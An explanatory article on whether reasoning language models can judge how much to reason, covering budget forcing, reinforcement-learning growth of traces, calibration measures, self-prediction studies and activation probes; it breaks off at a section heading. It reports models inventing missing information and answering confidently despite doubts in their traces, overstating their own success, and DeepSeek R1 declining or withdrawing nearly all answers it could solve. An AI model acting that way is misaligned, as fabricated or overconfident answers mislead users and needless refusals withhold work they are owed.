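# Why language models cannot yet judge how much they need to reason

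## What does it mean for a language model to control how much it reasons?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers call this written work a reasoning trace, and they usually measure how much a model has reasoned by counting the trace's tokens, which can number from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

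Those tokens take time and cost money. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2, so a 500-token trace costs 2 cents and a 10,000-token trace costs 40 cents. The longer trace may turn a wrong answer into a right one on a hard problem but may add nothing on an easy one. Anthropic leaves much of the choice to the model. *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers, states that Claude "decides for itself whether to think and how much". To choose well, a model would need to judge how likely it is to solve the problem, whether more reasoning would change that, and how much a right answer matters to the person asking.

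### How a trace begins and ends

Alomrani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning on a Budget* that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. The text passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. The model can't do more computation for a difficult token, but it can write more tokens. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. A longer reasoning trace therefore amounts to more computation on the problem.

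A reasoning model ends its thinking by picking a special token. This token has some probability at every step, and once the model picks it, the trace ends and the answer begins. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this ability to end the trace as a key property of reasoning models. In the basic design, no separate component checks whether the reasoning is finished. The model picks the end token the same way it picks any other, using next-token predictions shaped by training.

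If the model doesn't produce the end token in time, an outside limit cuts it off. For Claude models hosted on Amazon's cloud service, the programmer's cap on output covers both the thinking and the answer, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. Programmers cannot see the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, but the tokens take up room in the context window (the text a model can work with at once) and OpenAI bills for them. If the reasoning reaches the cap, a user can therefore be charged without getting an answer.

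Researchers can also override a model's decision to stop reasoning, and the result gives some evidence of how good that decision was. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *s1* with a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten a trace, they insert the end token, and the model moves on to its answer. To lengthen one, they block the end token and add the word "Wait" instead. In their example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

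The word "Wait" contains no information about raspberries, so the model already had what it needed to find the mistake but stopped too soon. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 American high-school competition math problems, budget forcing raised the model's score from 15 problems (50%) to 17 (56.7%). The gain levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the end token too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token* replaced "Wait" with a token trained to extend reasoning. The trained token raised accuracy further where "Wait" had already helped, but brought no statistically significant benefit where "Wait" had done nothing. This suggests that some stops are premature but many are not, and a rule that always forces the model to continue does not distinguish between them.

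### Why the traces grew long

Long traces arose through trial and reward, without anyone having to write examples by hand for models to imitate. The clearest public account is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0 (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). The model also earned a reward for putting its working and answer between the proper markers, but nobody graded the working itself.

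The arithmetic matters for what came later. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and the training method scored every attempt against its own group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 have the proper format. The average reward for accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The score doesn't depend on length, so a right answer after 300 tokens scores the same as one after 30,000. If all 16 attempts are right, each reward equals the average and each attempt scores zero, so a question the model always solves doesn't train it to reason more briefly.

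Under this scheme the average response grew steadily, from hundreds of tokens into the thousands, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The fuller technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives accuracy by difficulty on another set of competition problems, which people had graded from level 1 to level 5. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 climbed from about 55% to 90%. The team also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the traces and found five to seven times as many as at the start.

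Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the model's own adaptation, but the maximum length they set also played a part. They capped attempts at 32,768 tokens until training step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that length and accuracy both jumped when the cap doubled. The word "wait", nearly absent early in training, became frequent after about step 8,000, which is close enough to the change of cap that it may not be purely the model's own discovery.

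A cap is also the only part of this kind of training that penalizes length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that responses hitting the limit get zero reward even when their reasoning is valid. In two of the surveyed projects, responses settled well below the limit, at around 9,000 tokens out of 24,000 allowed in Light-R1 and about 5,000 out of 16,000 in DAPO.

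Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen traces. *Rank-R1* (2025) used it to train models to pick the most relevant document for a search query, and rewards rose throughout training with no noticeable increase in length. The paper's explanation is that the task needs little reasoning and that the starting models had already learned to follow instructions. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers gave a small model extra reward for longer responses. Its responses grew longer, but its accuracy barely changed. Length seems to grow usefully when longer reasoning earns more reward on the task itself. A model trained this way learns what length worked best on average for problems like those in its training. Judging whether the next thousand tokens will help on a particular problem is a different skill, which the reward does not directly measure.

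### Monitoring and control

Psychologists describe that skill in terms that IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, traces to Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 divided thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person reads, remembers or solves a problem. At the meta level, they keep track of how that is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, and control carries it back. For example, a reader who checks whether they understand a difficult page is monitoring, and if they don't understand it, slowing down or rereading is control.

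For a reasoning model, the object level is its work on the problem. Monitoring, also called self-evaluation, would be any estimate, in words or in the model's internal activity, of its chance of success or of whether its current answer is right. Control would be whatever changes as a result, such as switching methods, checking again or producing the end token. A model might have a good estimate and keep writing regardless, or it might stop at a sensible length out of habit, without making any estimate. A trace full of "wait" and "let me check" doesn't show that the model is monitoring or controlling its reasoning, since it can learn to write those words as a style that tends to precede right answers.

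Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, complain that researchers often use "metacognition" for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Psychologists use the word for monitoring and control together. The paper also finds the evidence divided. Some experiments suggest that models can monitor themselves, but in others their confidence judgements fall well short. People are an imperfect standard for comparison, since weak students often overestimate themselves and prepare too little, while underconfident students put their effort in the wrong places.

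### What the right amount would be

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps. Underthinking is stopping, or abandoning a line of reasoning, before it has helped. Alomrani and colleagues give the example of a model that overthinks by reasoning at length about "1+1=?". They also describe a measure of overthinking, which divides the number of tokens a model needs to first reach the correct answer by the total it writes. A model that first reaches the correct answer at token 200 and stops at token 1,000 scores 0.2. The measure is useful but a little unfair, because computing it requires the correct answer, which the model isn't given. Some of the 800 later tokens may be checking that was reasonable at the time.

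DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, adjusts how much it reasons to the difficulty of the task, but only roughly. Guo and colleagues report that it spends fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, but still overthinks some of the simple ones. Wu and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they write, in a November 2025 survey of adaptive reasoning, that current models reason in the same way whatever the difficulty of the task.

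Wu and colleagues also offer a definition of what a model should be aiming for. It should choose its reasoning so as to maximise

expected performance − λ × cost

where λ (lambda) is the price of reasoning in units of performance. Some invented numbers show how it works. Say that a right answer is worth $2 to the user and that 1,000 tokens cost 4 cents, as they do with Claude Fable 5.2. Count a right answer as 1, and λ is 0.02 per thousand tokens. The model can write either a short trace of 200 tokens or a long one of 5,000.

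| Problem | Chance of success, short | Chance of success, long | Net value, short | Net value, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 96% | 0.946 | 0.86 |
| B | 20% | 70% | 0.196 | 0.60 |
| C | 5% | 6% | 0.046 | −0.04 |

The long trace is worth its cost only on B. Problem A is too easy to need it and C is too hard to benefit, so the choice depends on how much the extra reasoning improves the odds of a right answer, not on difficulty alone. Decision theorists call that improvement, less its cost, the value of computation. If the right answer is worth only 25 cents, λ rises to 0.16, the value of the long trace on B falls to −0.10, and the short trace is better on every problem, even though the problems and the model are the same.

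Alomrani and colleagues present a similar adaptive objective alongside a simpler one, in which the user sets a budget and the model does as well as it can within it. They consider the adaptive objective more practical because nobody has to set a budget in advance, though someone still has to choose λ.

The survey by Wu and colleagues lists three open challenges, each corresponding to something assumed in the table. In self-evaluation, a real model has to estimate the percentages. In meta-reasoning, it has to use them to choose which reasoning to do and when to stop. Human-aligned control concerns λ and anything else the user wants from the model's effort. Users today express these preferences mostly through coarse settings such as "low" or "high".

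The table also leaves out the computation needed to decide how to reason. Choosing the better trace for each problem yields an average net value of 0.53, against 0.47 for always writing the long one. The difference is equivalent to about 2,900 tokens per problem. A model that uses more than that to decide how much to think would do better to write the long trace every time.

### When is a confidence estimate good enough?

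A model that gives itself a 70% chance on each of ten problems and then solves seven of them is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But its confidence doesn't help decide which problems need more effort, because it is the same for the three problems the model failed as for the seven it solved.

A second model attempts the same ten problems and gives 40% to each of the seven it goes on to solve and 30% to each of the three it fails. Its calibration is poor, since it solves every problem to which it gave 40%. But its discrimination, which Liu and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity, is perfect, because every problem it solves ranks above every problem it fails. Anyone with extra tokens to use would know which three problems to use them on.

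The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second scores 1. When the outcome is a matter of degree, such as how often a model fails each problem over many attempts, researchers use a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings agree.

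A model needs both properties to control its effort. Discrimination is enough to rank problems, but the objective weighs the chance of success against the effort required, so the model's percentages must match how often it succeeds. Comparing models also requires care, because a model's ability at the task can affect how well its confidence appears to separate successes from failures. Liu and colleagues describe a correction from psychology, the M-ratio, which divides a measure of that separation by a measure of task performance.

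Even an estimate that passed all these tests would only predict success at the current level of effort. After a short trace, the chance of success is low for both problem B (20%) and problem C (5%). A model that gave its spare tokens to the problem it was least sure of solving would give them to C.

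## Can a model tell in advance whether it will solve a problem?

To fill in the table of success rates for itself, a model would have to estimate its chances of solving a new problem with a short trace and with a long one, before writing either. Researchers have mostly tested whether a model that has just read a problem can predict if it will get it right, which is a simpler task. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on average. Later experiments are less encouraging, partly because they test whether the prediction depends on the model making it or only on the problem.

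### What models say when asked

The simplest test is to ask the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks. They told each model to estimate its percentage chance of solving the task in one attempt, without solving it, and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate run. For reasoning models, the researchers set the reasoning budget to zero, because otherwise a model could solve the task in its hidden trace and then report the result as a prediction.

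Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still did better than chance at giving higher percentages to the tasks they would solve than to those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models did improve. People may be no better. Barkan and colleagues cite an earlier study, on trivia and hand-drawn illustrations, in which models told their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better.

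More recent models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a command-line task and estimated their chance of success before acting. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell. Each model's two gaps are close, so subtracting a fixed amount from its estimates would remove most of the average error. But someone would first have to measure that amount from the model's results, and the subtraction would not help the model tell which tasks it will solve.

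Uncorrected overconfidence about quick answers would lead a model to stop reasoning too early. In the earlier table, a short trace solves problem B 20% of the time and a long one 70%. If a model estimated the short trace's chances at 65%, the long trace would appear to add only 5 points. The extra 4,800 tokens are worth using only for a gain of more than 9.6 points, so the model would stop after the short trace and usually be wrong.

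Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask about. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) collected other self-reports from 12 models on 38 tasks. Ratings of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did, especially for open-source models and harder tasks. But a rating can predict success without reflecting any self-knowledge, just as a student can correctly judge that an exam is difficult without knowing how well prepared they are.

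### Is the model judging itself or the problem?

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate the two. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to tell which questions it in particular can answer before attempting them, beyond any signal that all models share. They tested 20 models on 421 to 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (SQuAD, without its usual Wikipedia passages), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), law (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and the harder Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). Before attempting each question, the model said yes or no to whether it could answer it.

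If two models placed questions on the same scale from easy to hard, and each answered yes to everything below its own threshold, one might answer yes to 90 questions out of 100 and the other to 60. The 60 would all be among the 90, so the models would disagree only where the first answered yes and the second answered no. Moran and Whiting used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two models' underlying scales agree whatever their thresholds, and then looked for a single scale that would explain all the correlations together.

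On SQuAD, one shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. MMLU-Pro and LegalBench also showed a shared scale, though a weaker one. On these factual tasks, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The mathematics and programming benchmarks showed no single shared scale, but the method's statistical assumptions failed there, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

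The models' results also line up along one main scale, so a shared confidence scale would be useful if it matched that one. Across all SQuAD questions, the correlation between the two scales was 0.591. It fell to 0.230 on the contentious questions, meaning those that between 10% and 90% of the models got right and between 10% and 90% said they could answer. On Omni-MATH it fell from 0.431 to 0.075, and on MATH from 0.209 to zero. Removing the easiest and hardest questions will shrink almost any correlation, which explains some of this fall. Still, the contentious questions are where a model most needs a good estimate.

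#### Does the more confident model do better?

If model A predicts that it will solve a question and model B predicts that it won't, A should do better than B on questions like that one, provided each has some insight into its own abilities. Moran and Whiting tested this for every pair of models, using a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in results. A value of 1 would mean that the more confident model always did better, and 0 would mean that confidence was unrelated to results. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

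Even these small correlations can arise without self-knowledge. If one model fails every problem and always predicts failure, and another solves every problem and always predicts success, their predictions will correlate with their accuracy even though neither model assessed the individual questions. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

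They also calculated the correlation they would expect if each model's confidence tracked its own results as well as it does now, but independently of the other models. To do this, they kept each model's confidence and result on a question paired, and shuffled the questions separately for each model. On every benchmark except MATH, the real correlation was significantly lower than the shuffled one. Most of what a model's yes or no reveals about its own results also applies to other models' results.

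MATH was only an apparent exception. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that many of the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, had started solving it and based their answer on how that went. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where its median was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs of two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models.

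The paper takes this as a sign that the reasoning models were computing rather than introspecting. The lack of a correlation between two reasoning models is harder to interpret, though. Two models that have both worked on a problem should, if anything, have good evidence about their own answers, but they may have agreed too often on MATH for a difference to show. Either way, trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it, but it uses the tokens that an advance estimate is supposed to save.

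#### What the reasoning text gives away

Moran and Whiting then looked for information missing from the yes-or-no answers. They picked a representative model for each benchmark (two for SQuAD), asked it about each question 20 times with some randomness, and used the share of yeses as its confidence. They compared this with the average answer of all the models, and with a simple classifier trained to predict whether the model would be right. The classifier used only surface features of the text, such as length, digits and counts of words like "maybe", "because" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROC of each, where 0.5 is chance.

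| Benchmark and model | Model's own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier, question only | Classifier, question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
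| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

In six of the seven rows, the average of all the models predicts a model's success better than the model's own confidence does, and in the seventh they do equally well. The classifier beats the model on LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Even without seeing the reasoning, it does at least as well as the model on those three, and seeing the reasoning raises its score by between 0.07 and 0.13. So on at least some benchmarks, the reasoning a model writes about its chances contains information that its verdict doesn't reflect. However, the classifier had the advantage of learning from graded answers, which the model didn't have.

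Two other results also show no advantage for a model in predicting its own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. When the models saw the questions and the responses, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both. In another comparison, the two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and about equally good at predicting Llama's.

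*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) covers predictions of a model's behaviour more generally. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when models had only an abstract description of the test, 0.19 when they also had their own past results, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 using the same past results, compared with the models' own 0.19, so the useful information was in the results and other models could use it too.

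Moran and Whiting's method also has limits. A single yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was, and some questions may be ambiguous, especially without their passages. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest available. Their results rule out a large effect only in the models they tested, and only when those models answer yes or no.

### Do models act on their estimates?

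Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own success by offering it a series of programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and was shown the result if it accepted. The test used 512 sequences of nine contracts, and the model could solve half the tasks. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

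The models' decisions were consistent with their stated chances of success. Each accepted contracts when its estimate was above a fairly steady threshold and declined the rest, as a rational but cautious contractor would. They earned less than they could have because their estimates were too high. Experience helped some of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made roughly zero profit. Sonnet became more cautious about all contracts but no better at telling good ones from bad.

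These results look worse given how the tasks were chosen. For most of the models, the contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A model could therefore do well just by having a sense of which tasks are hard for language models in general, without any insight into its particular strengths.

In a third experiment, on real software repairs, reasoning models that were allowed to reason predicted their success no better than the other models did. Several models also grew more overconfident as they worked.

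#### Delegating to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models by their decisions instead of asking how confident they are. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has already seen. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible as a team. A model with some access to its own uncertainty should pass the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured how closely the model's choices to answer or pass matched its results on an earlier test, after controlling for visible cues such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty.

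Many models showed a real but weak effect, with a highest correlation of 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The best model's correlation rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced earlier results with the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, which is closer to what the model could have had access to at the time. Cues about what people would find hard often influenced the models just as much, and some misled them. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them.

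Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were especially reluctant to delegate, which Ackerman suggests may be a habit from training. A weak result in the game therefore doesn't always mean a weak signal inside the model.

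A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different answer. Several models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral prompt, but at best about half as much as they should have.

#### Monitoring after the answer and choosing before it

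In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) compared judgements that models made before and after answering. The battery has 524 items in six areas. In five of them, a model answers and then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Eight of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at 39.4 percentage points. Five models kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it scored 100% in four of the areas.

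In the sixth area, the model must first choose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli counts it among the models that monitor their answers but don't regulate their effort beforehand. That is hard to establish from the scores. Sonnet averaged 0.910 over 72 questions, which means about 65 of its 71 direct answers were right. If it had known which six it would miss and taken hints on those, it would have gained at most three points out of 72, so answering nearly everything directly was close to the best policy. R1 is a clearer failure, since it declined 98.6% of the questions and scored 0.253.

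#### Questions that no amount of reasoning can answer

More reasoning barely helped with Problem C in the earlier table. Unanswerable questions are the extreme case, and a model that recognised one early could skip the reasoning entirely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others leave out essential information, such as a question about a dog's medicine dose that doesn't give the dog's weight. A model passes if it says that it doesn't know, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

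Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining on unanswerable questions, and reasoning models were worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training for reasoning had reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. When they raised the token budget of the reasoning model s1.1 from 512 to 4,096, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but its abstention on unanswerable ones either didn't improve or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

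The traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. A model might note that some information was missing, then invent it and answer confidently. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, so the failure seems to depend partly on how the model interprets its task. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain when it is not.

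### Reading an estimate from the activations

As a model reads a problem, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Before the model writes its first token, these activations might already contain an unstated forecast of whether it will solve the problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to look for this forecast in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*.

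They began by having each model attempt a set of problems several times and recording how often it succeeded. For each problem they also saved the activations at one of the formatting tokens that come after the question and before the reply. Call that list of numbers h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted success = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Training finds the weights that make this total as small as possible over all the training problems:

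Σ (actual success − w · h)² + α‖w‖²

The first part penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting quirks of the training problems. The researchers used logistic regression to predict a single success or failure, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. They chose the layer, the token and α on one set of problems and tested the probe on another. They left the language model unchanged.

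#### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the most informative test, using about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Each problem has a human difficulty score, calculated from the results of large numbers of students, and a model difficulty score, which is how often a particular model fails it. They trained separate probes to predict the two scores and compared them with a method that uses only the words in the problem. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted and true scores. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with three effort settings.

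| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success, from activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success, from words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

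The probes predicted how hard problems are for students much better than how hard they are for the model itself, and the gap widened as GPT-OSS reasoned more. Some of this may come from the labels. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem, so it could take just six values, and at high effort the model probably solved a large share of problems on all five attempts. These ties limit how high a rank correlation can go. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen models made 50 attempts at each problem and their probes still reached a correlation of only 0.64.

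Still, how hard a problem is for a model is not just a noisy version of how hard it is for people. At every effort setting, the probe for GPT-OSS's success predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did. This is compatible with what Moran and Whiting found. Different language models may largely find the same problems hard, but not the ones that people find hard.

GPT-OSS's reasoning traces were longer on problems that people find harder, and this correlation was stronger at higher reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the model uses more tokens on problems people find hard, even when it can reliably solve them. But success rates were lower when traces were longer, so length also partly reflected how hard the problems were for the model.

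#### Why more reasoning makes the forecast harder

In another test, the probes predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct. For GPT-OSS, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. One plausible reason is that more can go right or wrong after the probe's reading when the trace is longer.

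A probe with an extra layer, which can pick up relationships that a weighted sum can't, reached 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the information is still there in a less accessible form. This evidence is shaky, because the same kind of probe did worse than the linear one at medium effort (0.67), and its rank correlation was only 0.11 when predicting success rates on the competition problems at high effort. The AUROC average also covers just three sets, one of which is AIME 2025. GPT-OSS solved 93.3% of that set's 30 problems at high effort, so a third of the average depends on where the probe ranked two failures. On programming problems, linear probes scored 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69, so there was little decline to recover from.

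#### What the forecasts are worth

Imperfect forecasts can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs in an objective like the one in the previous section, with the predicted chance of success as the expected performance, and sent each problem to the option that scored highest. The five options were two small models and GPT-OSS at its three effort settings, so the choice partly determined how much GPT-OSS reasoned. On MATH, this method matched the 92% accuracy of always using GPT-OSS at high effort, at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy at 37% lower cost.

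On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the system settled on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 94.5% right for $0.34. GPT-OSS at high effort got 94.4% for $2.40. Anyone could have made that saving by comparing the models' averages and using Qwen for every problem, without judging problems individually. The results on MATH and AIME are better evidence that the forecasts help. A system with perfect forecasts would do better still, and the researchers found that forecast quality was what limited theirs.

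### Does the model know what the probe reads?

Even if measurements of a model can predict whether it will solve a problem, the model may not be able to estimate its own chances. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a patient's risk of a stroke from their blood pressure because the doctor has followed thousands of other patients and seen what happened to them. The patient, who lacks that record, may have no idea of the risk.

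A probe is also fitted to a record of the model's past results. For MATH, it learned its weights from 6,000 problems labelled with the model's successes and failures, which the model doesn't have access to. The model's activations contain features that correlate with success, such as a problem's topic or how involved it looks, but the probe learns from the labels how those features relate to results. The words of a problem alone predict success with a correlation of up to 0.47, which suggests that some of these features are properties of the question.

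The case that a model knows whether it will succeed is stronger if the model also uses the signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that models do this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions and measured the probability each model put on its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The less confident a model had been, the more likely it was to abstain, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of other factors, such as the question's topic.

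They also changed the confidence directly in one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered confidently and subtracted the average over 25 it had answered hesitantly. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This is good evidence that an internal signal of confidence influences what the model does. But Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the signal tracks the model's accuracy. The experiment also tested only facts that a model can recall at once, without a reasoning trace.

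*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model's activations at the end of a question reflect how consistently it would give the same answer if asked repeatedly. Consistent answers are often correct, so a probe trained to predict success would pick up this signal. But a model with a firm misconception also answers consistently. A probe that relied on consistency would wrongly predict success in that case, and so would a model that used the same signal to judge itself.

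The most direct test of self-knowledge is whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether each of three similarly sized models would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Overall, the other model's activations predicted correctness about as well. The researchers suspected that this was because the models succeed and fail on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics. A probe that predicts one model's success will then usually be right about another's.

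So they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which held for every pairing they tried. On mathematics, a model's own activations still had no advantage. The models were small and not trained for long reasoning, although a larger one with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

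Ashuach and colleagues also found that the advantage on facts grows through the layers, which would make sense if the model retrieves the answer as it reads the question. The activations at the end of the question may then show whether it has retrieved the fact. With a mathematics problem, most of the work is still to come at that point, and some of what determines whether the model will solve it may not exist until the model starts to reason.

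## Can a model tell when it has reasoned enough?

A model partway through a reasoning trace has more information than it had when it first read the problem. It has a record of what it has tried, and it may already have an answer. To find out how well models decide when to stop, researchers first need to know where in a trace the model could have stopped.

### Where the right answer first appears

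The usual method is to cut a finished trace at successive steps and ask for an answer at each cut. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split traces at line breaks. After each step they add a line in which the model says it suddenly has the answer, followed by the start of an answer box for it to complete. They also do this before any reasoning, to see whether the model needed to reason at all. The model writes each trial answer on a separate branch, as *CALM* (2026) describes, which leaves the original trace unchanged. The first cut that gives the right answer marks the least reasoning that would have been enough. Changing the wording of the added line or the random seed made little difference to which problems needed the most reasoning.

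In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculate the ratio that Alomrani and colleagues describe, but in steps instead of tokens. In their example, a model reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem in 500 tokens and then writes another 452, so the ratio in tokens is 500/952, or about 0.53. They tested three models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found unnecessary steps in over half of the samples. Qwen3-8B, the most capable of the three, did little better than a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

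Even so, the extra tokens may have been worth buying. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, 452 tokens cost about 1.8 cents. If a right answer is worth $2, the extra checking breaks even if it raises the chance of a right answer by 0.9 percentage points. Long traces also sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, which is a stronger objection to them than the price.

### How often further reasoning changes the answer

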